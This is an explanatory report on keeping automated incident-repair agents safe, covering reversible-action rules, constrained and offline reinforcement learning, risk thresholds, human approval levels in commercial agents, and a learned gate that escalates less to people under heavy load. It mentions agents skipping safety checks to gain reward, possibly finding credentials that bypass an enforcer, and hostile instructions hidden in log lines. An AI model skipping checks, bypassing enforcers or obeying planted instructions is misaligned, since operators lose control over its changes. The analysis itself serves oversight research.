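In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) replace the score with a simple rule. Their system helps security teams investigate and contain intruders in a company network. It can collect information freely, but a second agent must check its reasoning before it takes a reversible action, such as quarantining an e-mail inbox. Irreversible actions, such as wiping data, need a person's approval. Every proposal must include a script for reversing it, which an analyst can run with one click.

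The system also rehearses each action in a copy of the network. This should reveal, for instance, that an action would disconnect much of the company by cutting off its only DNS server, which translates names into network addresses. A reversal script would be little use if the analyst needed that server to run it.

This rule is easy to explain, but somebody still has to decide what counts as reversible. Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify disconnecting a computer as irreversible, although a technician can reconnect it, and ending a user's live session as reversible, although the user may lose unsaved work. The paper also contradicts itself about how much the system may do alone, since other passages require a person to approve every change to the infrastructure.

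The tests don't show whether the rule works. The learned policy detected 87% of attacks with 91% precision, and the system took a median of 6.3 seconds to produce a recommendation. But the policy chose only how to investigate and when to give a verdict. Vallabhaneni and colleagues didn't measure how often a reversal script worked or whether the rehearsal caught a harmful action.

### Harm before the undo

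When STRATUS restores the settings after a bad repair, it doesn't help customers whose payments have already failed. On AIOpsLab, STRATUS took about 17.5 seconds per step, so a transaction of 20 commands could last almost six minutes. If a shop takes 100 payments a minute and a bad repair makes half of them fail, 300 payments would fail in six minutes. Five such attempts would make 1,500 payments fail, yet Transactional No-Regression would hold throughout. Under Bindschaedler's definition, each attempt would be harmful because the service got much worse for more than 30 seconds.

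A supporter of undo could propose stopping a repair once severity rises too far above its starting point. In the illustrations by Chen and colleagues, a ceiling of 8 points would have separated the good repairs, which raised severity by at most 6 or 7, from the faulty program, which raised it by 9 on the way to 15. For an unfamiliar repair, though, an engineer would have to predict how far a good repair would raise severity before lowering it, and undo was meant to avoid such predictions. It would be easier for the shop to keep the enforcer's limit on serving replicas in force during every attempt, so that the agent experiments only while there is capacity to spare.

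### Payments and other effects outside the system

Suppose a bad repair causes a shop's service to charge some customers twice. Restoring the settings stops the double charges but doesn't return any money. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the old state may not be enough when a repair affects an application's own data or outside parties. The shop can issue refunds as compensating transactions, but a refund may arrive after a customer's bank has charged an overdraft fee.

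Brown and Patterson handled some outside effects by delaying them. When their server couldn't deliver a message, it sent the sender a notice that it would keep trying, then waited, typically for four hours, before reporting a final failure. If the operator fixed a bad setting in that time, the message still arrived. After the final report, the system would no longer deliver the message, because the sender might already have responded to the failure in some other way. If a repair changed or removed a message that a user had already seen, the system put an explanation and an apology in the user's inbox.

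The shop could likewise hold new payments as pending until a repair has passed its checks, and only then charge the cards. This would work for an online order that ships the next day, but not for a customer waiting for a ticket to a film that starts in five minutes.

### Changes by other people and programs

STRATUS allows only one of its agents to change the system at a time, but this rule doesn't cover engineers or other software. Suppose an agent increases the number of replicas from four to six, and an engineer then adds a seventh. If the agent's repair fails, STRATUS restores the saved number, four, which also removes the engineer's replica.

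A compensating action would remove two replicas and correctly leave five. Korth and his co-authors designed compensation to cancel one change while preserving the work of others. It is easy here because adding and removing replicas gives the same total in any order. If the agent and the engineer had both edited the same connection setting, simple subtraction would not separate their changes. Somebody also has to define a compensating action for each kind of repair, which brings back the fixed list that Brown and Patterson wanted to avoid.

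Locking everyone else out while the agent works would prevent such conflicts, but during an outage the shop's engineers would have to wait up to six minutes for an agent that may be making things worse.

### When the undo itself fails

Korth and his co-authors require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun. A live system can't always guarantee this, since the original fault or the failed repair may have damaged the tools that the undo needs. Even in GuardedAct's tests, where the sandbox checked beforehand that a rollback was feasible, one rollback in ten failed. If STRATUS had the same failure rate and each undo failed independently, the chance of at least one failure in five undos would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). After a failed undo, the proof of Transactional No-Regression no longer applies.

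Regular use makes an undo more dependable. Brown and Patterson's system processed everyday requests with the same code it used for replay, so that bugs would show up before an emergency. The shop could practise too, by rolling back the settings of one healthy replica at a quiet time each week.

Practice can't make a restart reversible, because restarting erases whatever the program held in memory. This seriously limits a rule that allows only reversible repairs, since a restart is one of the simplest and most useful. Under GuardedAct's scores, the agent could roll back the settings of all four replicas without asking, but if a restart were the only suggested repair, it would need a person's permission to restart one faulty replica.

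## The case for training the agent to a risk limit

An enforcer can stop a repair agent from taking too many replicas out of service, but it can't determine whether a particular restart will help or do harm. In Bindschaedler's simulation, 24% of repairs did harm even though all of them used approved actions on permitted services. To avoid such repairs, the agent has to estimate from the symptoms whether a restart is likely to help and what it might break. It also has to learn when to leave the system alone, because a wrong repair can do more damage than the original fault.

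Supporters of this view therefore build the limit into training. Engineers set how much harm they will accept on average, then train the agent to fix as many faults as possible within that limit. An enforcer can still check the agent's repairs, but the agent should propose fewer bad ones.

### Learning without causing outages

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, and on a live system the errors affect customers. Metzger, Quinton and colleagues (2019), in *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems*, give the example of software with ten optional features, which allow 1,024 combinations. A learner that tries combinations at random may switch on every feature at once and slow the service down. Learning can also take too long to be useful. According to *RAPID*, the best RL controllers for cloud resources can need several hours of initial learning, while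 many cloud workloads run for less than an hour or two.

In *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, Tesauro, Jong and colleagues at IBM (2006) give two reasons why live training performs badly. The first policy may be arbitrarily poor, and the learner has to keep trying actions that it estimates to be inferior. Their earlier system made one decision in ten at random.

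They solved this by letting an existing controller run the system and training the learner offline on the records. The test system had eight servers, shared between two simulated trading websites and a batch of long calculations. Every five seconds, a controller decided how many servers each should have. A website earned up to 50 points for fast responses and lost up to 150 for slow ones. The existing controller used a queuing model, which predicts response times from the rate of requests and the number of servers. A neural network then went through the recorded situations, decisions and points thousands of times, and learned to estimate how many points each decision would bring in the long term.

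The new controller picks the decision with the highest estimate. Suppose that in some situation, adding a server and then following the old controller earns more than following the old controller throughout. By a classic result, switching to the better choice in every such situation cannot lower the expected total, provided the estimates are right.

The learned controller earned 10.0% more than the best queuing model under one type of traffic and 11.9% more under another. When Tesauro and colleagues made each reassigned server unavailable for 4.5 seconds, the advantage grew to 16.4% and 27.9%. Under heavy load, the queuing model kept moving servers back and forth, while the learned controller kept its allocation steady. If the hardware or payment terms changed, the operator could return to the queuing model and collect new records.

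These experiments needed no random actions, which is encouraging for repairs. But the system chose a new allocation every five seconds, so a bad one was soon replaced and data was plentiful. Faults are rarer than allocation decisions, and mistakes in fixing them last longer. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Automatic Error Recovery* (Zhu and Yuan, 2007) applied RL to repair, and *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies* (Shani and Meek) showed how to improve a data centre's hand-made recovery controller from records of the controller's past repairs, without exploration.

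Other researchers still trained on the running system but made the learning easier to set up. Older methods often required an engineer to divide measurements such as response time into ranges and to choose how often the agent should experiment. Palm, Metzger and Pohl (2020), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Self-adaptive Information Systems*, used policy-based RL, in which a neural network takes the measurements directly and gives a probability for each action. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out well. The agent experiments less as these probabilities approach 1, so nobody has to tune an exploration rate. paluno's *Artificial intelligence takes over the job of software engineers* reports that the method learned suitable adaptations in first tests on web applications and business processes. The method removed much of the manual work, but customers were still affected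 by the agent's early attempts.

Live experiments can be acceptable when every option is reasonable. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* describes earlier services that compared responses to hardware failures in production, using A/B tests and multi-armed bandits, which gradually favour whichever option has worked best. A shop would not include restarting all four payment replicas in such a comparison, because that is not a reasonable option.

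### A limit on expected cost

Offline training avoids dangerous experiments, but a policy trained only for reward may still take dangerous actions. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number to each step, the cost, and limits its expected total:

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ε

Here each c is the cost at one step, and ε is the budget the operator sets. For a repair agent, the reward could be 1 for fixing the fault, and the cost 1 for a repair that fails or makes matters worse.

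The usual way to solve this problem is to turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form. If J_r is the expected total reward of a policy and J_c its expected total cost, training looks for the policy that maximises

J_r − λ(J_c − ε)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. After each round of training, λ goes up if the cost exceeded the budget and down if it stayed below.

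In the earlier example, skipping the safety check gained 2 points per repair but caused an outage once in a hundred repairs, and somebody had to set the outage penalty above 200 points to stop it. In a CMDP, the shop instead sets a limit of one outage in 500 repairs (ε = 0.002), and training adjusts the multiplier to set the penalty.

At first λ is 0 and the agent always skips the check. Its outage rate of 0.01 is 0.008 over budget. If each round changes λ by 7,500 times the difference between the outage rate and the budget, λ rises by 60 a round and reaches 240 after four rounds. Skipping now gains 2 points but incurs a penalty of 0.01 × 240 = 2.4, so the agent starts checking. With no outages, the rate is 0.002 under budget and λ falls by 15 a round. After three rounds it is 195, and the agent skips again for one round, which raises λ to 255. From then on, the agent alternates between four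 rounds of checking and one of skipping, so its average outage rate is 0.002, equal to the budget.

The shop can state a limit it understands instead of guessing a penalty. But unlike a shield, such a limit still lets the agent skip some checks. The best policy in this example skips the check in one repair out of five, because an agent that maximises reward will use up whatever risk it is allowed.

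*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm intended to keep a neural network's policy within the limit throughout training. The agent still learns by interacting with its environment, though, so it needs a safe place to practise.

### Why offline training has to be pessimistic

An agent that learns from logs has to estimate the value of repairs that nobody has tried in a given situation, and some of these estimates will be too high. Because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick the overestimated repairs. On a live system, a disappointing result would correct the estimate, but logs contain no results for repairs that were never tried.

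Suppose engineers have rolled back bad connection settings 40 times, and this fixed the fault 36 times. They have never tried switching to the standby database. The network correctly values the rollback at 0.9, but its estimate for the switch is 0.97 because the switch resembles repairs that worked elsewhere. An ordinary learner would choose the switch because its estimated value is higher.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty to the training error:

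β × (average value of the actions the new policy prefers − average value of the actions in the logs)

Reducing this penalty lowers the estimate for switching databases. It may also lower the estimate for the rollback, but the 40 recorded results pull the rollback's estimate back towards 0.9. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the logged actions as "anchored" in this way, while actions missing from the logs have no recorded results to raise their estimates. With a suitable β and some technical conditions, the estimated value of the policy is provably no higher than its true value.

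*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a common range of 1 to 10 for β and warns that the estimates can become too pessimistic to be useful. A pessimistic agent will also avoid good repairs that engineers never thought of, which is a loss when the fault is unfamiliar.

Pessimism also doesn't correct logs that are misleading about the repairs they do contain. Engineers might restart replicas for mild faults, with 95% success, and switch databases only for severe ones, with 60% success. A learner that can't tell how severe a fault is will rate restarting as the better repair, although a restart might never fix a severe fault. *Deoxys* (2024), which deals with unhealthy machines in large clouds, warns that offline methods must handle such hidden influences carefully. Assigning repairs at random would remove these influences, but offline training is meant to avoid such experiments.

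### An agent with three separate risk limits

*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods in an agent that repairs software. Another program diagnoses the fault and suggests repairs. The agent decides whether to carry one out, wait for more evidence, do nothing or call a person.

The agent earns 1 point for fixing a fault and nothing for a partial fix or for calling a person, and it loses points for a failure. A separate signal equals 1 whenever the agent carries out a repair that fails or makes matters worse. The expected value of this signal is the false remediation rate, and the operator sets a limit on it.

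A single cost hides differences between repairs. In one example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart would affect far more services and would be much harder to reverse. So before each repair, the agent also estimates three risks:

- **Blast radius** is the average, over all services, of the predicted chance that a service's health will change within 60 seconds. The model estimates how effects spread along the connections between services.
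- **Irreversibility** is 1 minus the predicted chance of a successful rollback, which the model learns from past rollbacks.
- **Uncertainty** measures how much five separately trained models disagree about the outcome. They should disagree most in situations unlike any in the logs.

Each risk has its own threshold, which can depend on the situation. The agent rejects a repair that exceeds any of them, so a high chance of rollback can't make up for a very large blast radius. It ranks the remaining repairs by a score that gives 60% weight to results from the eight most similar past incidents and 40% to a value learned by conservative Q-learning. It carries out the best repair only if a separate learned component rates that above calling a person.

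To test the agent, Dai and colleagues ran Train Ticket, a ticket-booking application with 41 services, and caused 1,664 faults of 11 kinds, including memory shortages, lost network packets and wrong clocks. They tried repairs in isolated copies of the system, which they reset each time. This produced 8,320 recorded decisions, of which they used 70% for training and 15% for the final test.

The "historical" logs came from a simulated operator that usually chose a suitable repair but made a quarter of its choices at random. Random choices are useful for training because they show what unusual repairs do, and they harm nobody when made in an isolated copy of the system. But real engineers don't choose a quarter of their repairs at random, so a company's own logs would contain far fewer unusual repairs. The test therefore supports practising in a copy more than it supports learning from ordinary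 incident records.

### Fewer bad repairs, and fewer repairs

The table gives the main results. A runbook is a written list of which repair to use for each kind of fault.

| Method | Faults resolved | False remediation rate | Decisions passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 0.183 | 0% |
| Language model with no risk check | 72.4% | 0.214 | 0% |
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 77.8% | 0.138 | 49.5% |
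| CMDP with one overall cost | 77.1% | 0.142 | 22.1% |
| Full method without the three risk limits | 73.1% | 0.201 | 3.8% |
| Full method | 78.6% | 0.112 | 36.5% |

The full method resolved the most faults and had the lowest false remediation rate, 39% below the runbook's. However, "resolved" includes faults that a person fixed after the agent passed them on.

The false remediation rate is a share of all decisions, including those the agent passed to a person, which never count as false remediations. The full method carried out repairs in at most 63.5% of decisions. Dividing its rate of 0.112 by 0.635 shows that at least 17.6% of those repairs were bad, against 18.3% for the runbook. Most of the improvement over the runbook therefore came from acting less often. Dai and colleagues don't report how the runbook performed on the incidents the agent handled itself, which would show whether the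 agent also chose better repairs.

The comparison with other learned agents is more favourable. When the researchers adjusted the agents to pass about 34% of decisions to people, the full method had a false remediation rate of 0.114, while the others had rates between 0.138 and 0.148. This means about 17% of the repairs it executed were false, compared with 21% to 22% for the others. The agent seems to have learned something about which repairs are too risky, but its advantage over a written list is unproven.

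Removing the conservative penalty raised the false remediation rate to 0.141, and combining the three risks into one number raised it to 0.152. Removing the risk limits checked before each repair raised it to 0.201, about twice the training budget of 0.10 and worse than the runbook. Dai and colleagues say that these limits reject only actions that the trained policy already gives little support, but then removing them should have made little difference. In this system, the checks appear to have improved safety more than the limit imposed in training did.

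### The measured rate against the budget

Dai and colleagues call the budget "a hard operational requirement", but the agent exceeded it at two of the three settings for which they give exact results.

| Budget ε | Measured false remediation rate | Decisions passed to a person | Bad repairs as a share of those executed (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.078 | 48.2% | 15.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.112 | 36.5% | 17.6% |
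| 0.20 | 0.162 | 18.4% | 19.9% |

The last column follows from the two before it. A stricter budget lowered the measured rate, but largely because the agent made fewer repairs.

Chance could explain the excess at 0.10. The test set had about 1,250 decisions, so the measured rate has a standard error of nearly 0.01. The excess at 0.05 is over four times its standard error and is probably real, although decisions about the same fault may not be fully independent.

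A trained agent can exceed its budget because training controls an estimate of the cost, calculated from logs. Dai and colleagues argue that the true rate should be at most

ε + ξ + ζ

where ξ is the largest error in the learned values and ζ is the error from using a limited number of the old operator's decisions to predict how a different policy would perform. For the result at 0.05 to fit this bound, the two errors must add up to at least 0.028, more than half the budget itself. The bound also assumes that the logs cover every situation and action that the agent will meet in use. The researchers accept that nobody can verify this in practice, and they describe their reasoning as "a behavioral-control argument, not a formal guarantee".

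Another problem is that the published algorithm calculates the cost from the repairs in the logs, not from those the new policy would choose. The old operator's failures stay the same when the policy changes, so raising λ would not teach the policy to avoid failures. The budget clearly affected the results, though, so the program that Dai and colleagues ran may calculate the cost differently. Anyone who wants to use the method would need to know how that program calculates it.

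An operator could allow for the excess by setting the budget below the rate they want. On this test system, a budget of about 0.08 would probably have produced a rate of 0.10. But the operator can find that adjustment only by testing the agent, and it may be wrong for another application or after a new release.

### Rare disasters and a good average

An agent may be unacceptable even if it stays within its budget. In this CMDP, every bad repair counts as 1, whether it clears a cache to no effect or destroys the shop's order records. With a budget of 0.10, an agent may make up to 100 bad repairs in 1,000. An agent that makes 50 bad repairs, including one that destroys the records, scores better than an agent that makes 80 harmless ones.

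Weighting worse outcomes more heavily helps, but the limit still applies to an average. If one repair in 1,000 causes a 60-minute outage and the rest cause none, the average is 3.6 seconds per repair, which looks harmless.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the standard CMDP as a limit on this average. Its title refers to Cantelli's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the average to limit the chance of a very bad outcome. If the cost has mean μ and variance σ², the chance that it is at least μ + k is no more than σ² / (σ² + k²). In the outage example, μ is 0.06 minutes and σ² is about 3.6, so the chance of an outage of ten minutes or more is at most 3.5%. The true chance is 0.1%. A shop that required the calculated bound to be below 1% would reject this policy, even though the policy might meet a limit on the average.

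Such a calculation still requires the outage to appear in the data. If the shop has records of 500 repairs under this policy, there is about a 61% chance that none of them caused the outage (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The average and variance would then both be zero, and the policy would look safe.

Checking the risks of each repair can help here, because it may be clear how much a repair would affect and whether it could be undone, even if it has never caused a disaster. In one of the test incidents, a network failure cut off part of the payment service. The runbook and conservative Q-learning both chose to restart a component that held transactions in progress, which could have corrupted them and affected six other services. The full method estimated the restart's irreversibility at 0.59, above the threshold of 0.55, so it rejected the restart and would have done so however much of its average budget remained.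 It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

The restart failed that check by a small margin, though, and would have passed if the model had put the chance of a successful rollback at 46% instead of 41%. Dai and colleagues don't explain how they set the thresholds. The estimates come from the same logs as the policy, so all five models may overlook the same danger and produce similar estimates, which would make the uncertainty look low. The blast-radius model also relies on a fixed map of the services, and the researchers warn that it may need retraining if the connections between services change quickly.

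These checks therefore make disasters that resemble something in the logs less likely, but they can't rule out a particular outcome. If the shop must always have two replicas serving, it should leave that requirement to an enforcer that counts them. It should use the learned estimates for judgements that nobody can write as a rule, such as whether a restart is worth the risk.

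## The case for leaving changes to people

On-call engineers already judge whether a restart is worth the risk, and many operators want to leave that decision with them. These operators let a repair agent read the telemetry and suggest causes, but a person makes or approves every change. jedi.be's *DevOps Modernization* (2026), a panellist's notes on a discussion among practitioners, argues that helping people decide faster is a bigger gain than automating the repair.

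Read-only access also guarantees that an agent cannot break the shop's limit on restarts, whatever it has learned and however badly it reasons, because it has no credentials for restarting replicas. This holds even if an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a log line. In June 2026, AWS gave this reason for restricting its DevOps Agent, which at the time could make no changes beyond opening tickets and support cases. But the guarantee covers only the agent's own actions, and an engineer can still act on its bad advice.

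### What Claude finds and what it misreads

Much of the case for leaving changes to people is that agents still diagnose problems unreliably. Palcuie, who keeps Anthropic's model Claude running, now turns to Claude before he opens his monitoring dashboards. He divides an incident into four stages borrowed from a US Air Force colonel: observe what is happening, orient (work out what it means), decide, and act. He calls Claude superhuman at observing but doesn't trust it to orient.

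Palcuie's best example of observing comes from New Year's Eve, when one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors (code 500). Claude traced the errors to image-processing code within seconds and kept investigating. The failing requests it opened contained exactly 22 images, and about 200 accounts had started sending such requests that night. These accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded, "stop looking at the 500s, this is fraud." Palcuie says he would have filed a bug and not called in the account abuse team.

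Palcuie's example involves a cache. While a language model writes an answer, servers store intermediate results so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for each new piece of text. If they lose these results, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and then both fall together. Claude mistakes this for a surge in demand and recommends more servers, which would leave the cache broken. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He can add the explanation to Claude's instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations the instructions don't cover.

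These are one engineer's recollections, so they don't give an error rate. Palcuie gave the talk in March 2026, and he expects models to improve. Still, Anthropic's engineers have unlimited use of Claude and sit near the researchers who train it. If they couldn't hand over their on-call work, engineers at most other companies probably couldn't either.

### Who answers for a repair, and who learns from it

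Even if an agent had better judgement, it would still be unclear who is responsible for its changes. After an outage, someone has to explain the decision and have the authority to change how the team works. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer on the team that runs the company's automated software tests describes one arrangement. Claude writes most fixes as pull requests, every pull request has a named human owner, and every change needs approval before it is merged. But naming an owner does little to establish responsibility if that person had no real chance to judge the change.

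The other worry is that engineers will forget how to repair systems. Palcuie says that senior engineers have seen more things break than others have, but aren't smarter. He asks what an engineer learns by approving a rollback that Claude suggested after finding the fault. Junior engineers would miss the easy incidents that prepare them for hard ones. He also fears that engineers will lose motivation, because people woken by a fault have a strong reason to remove its cause.

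This argument counts against having engineers approve an agent's repairs as well as against letting the agent act alone, because engineers who only press a button get little practice. To keep their skill, they would have to diagnose some incidents themselves, which would slow recovery.

Palcuie hopes that agents will take over routine repairs, which would free engineers to prevent faults, and he doesn't conclude that agents should be read-only. If Claude suggests undoing a recent change and the rollback is easy, he would do it and see whether the errors stop.

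### Five grades of authority

Operators can give an agent more or less authority over changes:

| Grade | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Investigates and reports | Chooses and makes the change |
| Propose | Writes out the exact change | Reviews it and puts it into effect |
| Act after approval | Makes each change once it has permission | Approves or refuses each change |
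| Act within a fixed list | Makes listed changes alone | Writes the list and handles everything else |
| Act freely | Makes any change its credentials allow | Reads about it afterwards |

One team may give its agents different levels of autonomy. The starter kit with Anthropic's article sets up a read-only agent, while the team's own Claude also proposes fixes. A separate agent, working with the engineer's permissions, releases new features to a small share of traffic, watches for problems, and automatically raises or lowers that share. The team therefore lets an agent act alone where the change can be turned off again.

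### What three products allow by default

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has moved furthest towards acting alone. In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that any action the agent took on a user's behalf required approval. By June 2026, the agent as a whole defaulted to "Review", in which it asks before changing Azure infrastructure. But incident response plans, which determine how it handles particular kinds of incident, defaulted to "Autonomous", in which it acts and then reports. Microsoft's documentation of these defaults recommends Review for production incidents, so an administrator has to change a new plan's setting to follow that advice.

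In review mode, the agent needs approval to change infrastructure but can send e-mails or post messages without it. Administrators can add rules that allow, forbid or require approval for particular tools, such as Microsoft's example of a rule that denies all delete commands. An operator could use such rules to implement the fixed-list grade.

AWS has been more cautious. Takayama (2026) reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that its DevOps Agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August 2026. The feature is off until an operator sets it up, and every change then needs approval. AWS supplies broad permissions for it, but after each approval the agent receives temporary credentials for only the approved operation. AWS also keeps a list of supported operations, and the agent will not delete resources even if a person approves. AWS wants operators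 to delete them themselves, using their own credentials.

Takayama tested the feature on two deliberately broken networks. In the first, he removed a firewall rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent produced a repair plan but couldn't carry it out because one of the steps wasn't on AWS's list. In the second, the agent found a missing network route, asked for approval, added the route and restored the application. The first test shows a drawback of a fixed list, which can block a repair even when the agent has a plan and a person is ready to approve it.

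Datadog announced its agent, now called Bits Investigation, in 2025. The agent investigates alerts on its own, according to *Meet the new Bits Investigation*, an undated company post by Green, Tai and Bujnowski. An engineer can use a chat to have it carry out seven follow-up actions, such as paging a colleague or creating a ticket. Customers who want rollbacks have to build a workflow that uses the agent's findings. Green and colleagues don't state whether such a workflow asks for approval by default, so customers should decide whether to require approval when they build it.

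### What an approval guarantees

Approval can guarantee that the agent makes no change without someone's consent. AWS's temporary credentials also prevent the agent from using that consent for a different operation, but neither measure ensures that the repair is good.

The safety benefit of human approval depends on how many bad proposals the reviewer catches. Suppose the shop's agent picks the wrong replica in 5% of cases. A reviewer who catches four out of five of these mistakes reduces the rate to 1%. If the reviewer approves everything, the rate stays at 5%, and the shop may take less care elsewhere because it believes someone is checking.

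Reviewers need time to catch mistakes, but an outage does more harm the longer it lasts. Palcuie says an engineer may take five to ten minutes to reach a computer after a page. If the shop receives 100 payments a minute, replica 4 handles a quarter of them, and half of those fail, about 125 payments will fail during a ten-minute wait. An engineer woken by the agent at 3 a.m. will also be tempted to approve whatever looks reasonable.

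The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account. Palcuie says that new members of his team immediately believe Claude's explanation when it mistakes a lost cache for a surge in demand. The graph they see fits both explanations, but directly measuring whether the cache is working would distinguish them. For the payment service, a reviewer could look up recent changes to replica 4's settings before reading the agent's diagnosis.

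Finally, the request has to describe what the repair will do. In Microsoft's sample request, the agent names a service that is short of memory, proposes to restart it and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. That is much better than a bare command, but a reviewer at the shop would also need to know how many other replicas are serving. That number can change after approval, so the shop should still keep its enforcer.

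Tests of repair agents have so far shown little about how well reviewers do their job. Cai and colleagues don't describe GuardedAct's reviewers, and Dai and colleagues' false remediation rate doesn't count any harm that people do.

Microsoft suggests keeping the agent in Review for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the kinds of repair that people consistently approve. But the approvals show only that reviewers agreed with the agent, which tired reviewers often do. Even a month of checking the results may not show whether the agent can safely act alone. If the agent has made ten repairs of one kind and all went well, its true failure rate for that kind could still be 26%, since an agent with that failure rate would make ten good repairs in a row about 5% of the time.

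The shop could test its reviewers directly by running drills in which the approval button does nothing. It could include some proposals it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. The drills would also give engineers some of the practice that Palcuie fears they will lose.

### A gate that asks less when operators are busy

If reviewers have limited attention, an agent could save it for the cases that need it most. Dai and colleagues built a learned gate that does this for their risk-limited agent. The gate takes in the load on the on-call team, the importance of the service, the severity of the incident, the confidence of the diagnosis and how central the service is. It multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant to get a number z, and converts z into an escalation value between 0 and 1:

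escalation value = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The agent carries out its chosen repair only if it rates the repair above the escalation value. Suppose it rates restarting replica 4 at 0.6. On a quiet day z might be 1, which gives an escalation value of 0.73, so the agent asks a person. During a busy outage with the same diagnosis and chosen repair, the higher load might lower z to −1 and the escalation value to 0.27, so the agent would restart the replica without asking.

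Dai and colleagues compared this with a gate that uses a fixed threshold:

| Load on the on-call team (from 0 to 1) | Passed to people, learned gate | Passed to people, fixed gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.8% | 7.2% |

The paper says that the fixed gate barely reduces escalation as load rises, but in its own figures escalation falls by about four-fifths. The learned gate reduces it by nine-tenths. The paper justifies the design by the scarcity of operators' attention: the agent should ask freely when people have time and refer only the most ambiguous cases to them when they don't.

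The overall results give this reasoning some support. At equal rates of escalation, the false remediation rate was 0.114 with the learned gate and 0.141 with the fixed one. The learned gate seems to have been better at selecting which cases to escalate. A reviewer may also prevent more harm by considering three difficult cases properly than by approving thirty with little scrutiny.

Human review almost disappears when operators are busiest. At a load of 0.8, the learned gate sends them fewer than three decisions in a hundred. High load often means several things have failed at once, which makes diagnosis harder and leaves less spare capacity if a repair goes wrong. The agent still rejects repairs that exceed its risk limits, but it estimates those risks from logs that may contain few incidents of this kind.

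It is also unclear how the gate learned to behave this way. Dai and colleagues trained it on whether past repairs had failed, and those labels don't record how much of a person's time a review would take. The simulated operators who produced the training logs became more likely to escalate as load rose, while the gate became less likely to.

An organization could instead respond to high load by calling in a second engineer or by restricting the agent to a short list of repairs until someone is free. Either would add expense or delay. Whether the learned gate is safer depends on how its unreviewed repairs turn out under heavy load, and Dai and colleagues don't report the false remediation rate by load.

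## Does a guarantee survive when the agent goes on learning?

Dai and colleagues tested their gate and their agent after training had finished. An agent in daily use may keep learning, so the version that restarts a replica on Friday may differ from the one engineers tested on Monday. Monday's guarantee can still apply if it describes only the payment service and the actions that can reach it, but it may not if it describes the agent's policy, because learning changes that policy.

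### Guarantees that mention the policy

The enforcer's limit on restarts and a worst-case shield don't depend on the agent's policy, so they still hold after any update to it, as long as their readings and the shield's model are correct and the agent can't bypass them. Learning may undermine that last condition, because an agent that tries many commands may find a credential or tool that bypasses the enforcer.

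Checking a model before each repair can still depend on the agent's policy, because the model's probabilities may come from repairs that an earlier policy chose. The shop estimated from the old agent's restarts that a restart clears a fault with probability 0.9. Suppose a restart clears 90% of crashes but only 10% of faults caused by bad settings, and the old agent restarted replicas only after crashes. Three attempts then clear a fault with probability 0.999. If an updated agent uses restarts equally often for both kinds of fault, the true probability is about 0.635. The replicas have not changed, but the model will keep predicting 0.999 until enough failures accumulate.

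| Assurance | What it describes | After the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent's credentials | Still holds |
| Enforcer or worst-case shield | Every action the agent could request | Holds if the readings and system model are right |
| Model check before each repair | The proposed repair and its estimated effects | Holds if the estimates still fit the faults the agent treats |
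| Undo | The saved state and the steps that restore it | Holds if those steps cover what the agent now does |
| Model of the agent's past behaviour | The old policy | Needs new recordings |
| Limit on average cost | The old policy | Needs a new test |
| Measured harm rate | The old policy | Needs a new test |

STRATUS's proof about undo holds regardless of how its agents choose their commands, but it assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. If an agent learns to repair order records directly, restoring the Kubernetes settings will no longer reverse everything it did. Somebody has to extend the undo steps whenever the agent learns new kinds of actions.

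The last three rows have a more basic problem. An expected cost is an average over what one policy does, so it changes when the policy changes. ProbGuard's chain, the false remediation rate of 0.112 and Bindschaedler's 50 harmless repairs all describe agents as they were when researchers tested them.

An old measurement can still be useful if the agent has changed only a little. Suppose the old version did harm in 2% of incidents, and a test of both versions on the same incidents shows that they choose different repairs in 3% of them. The new version can then do harm in at most 5% of such incidents, because it does no more harm than before where the two versions agree. Nobody has to judge whether the new repairs are harmful to calculate this bound. After a major round of training, though, the versions might disagree in 40% of incidents, and the resulting bound of 42% would be too high to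 be useful.

### What reinforcement learning rewards in practice

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *OpsLLM* how large such a change can be. They trained language models of three sizes to find the cause of software faults, first on about 15,000 questions and answers, then with reinforcement learning on 1,538 cases from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop made up of many small services. They caused the faults themselves, for example by exhausting a service's memory or dropping its network packets, so they knew the right answer in every case.

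For each fault, the model reads a condensed version of the telemetry and writes 32 diagnoses. Training then makes the diagnoses that scored above the group's average more likely. In the first stage a diagnosis can earn eight points:

- one for the correct format
- one for the right level (a whole service, a single replica or a machine)
- one for the right component
- up to five for the quality of the reasoning

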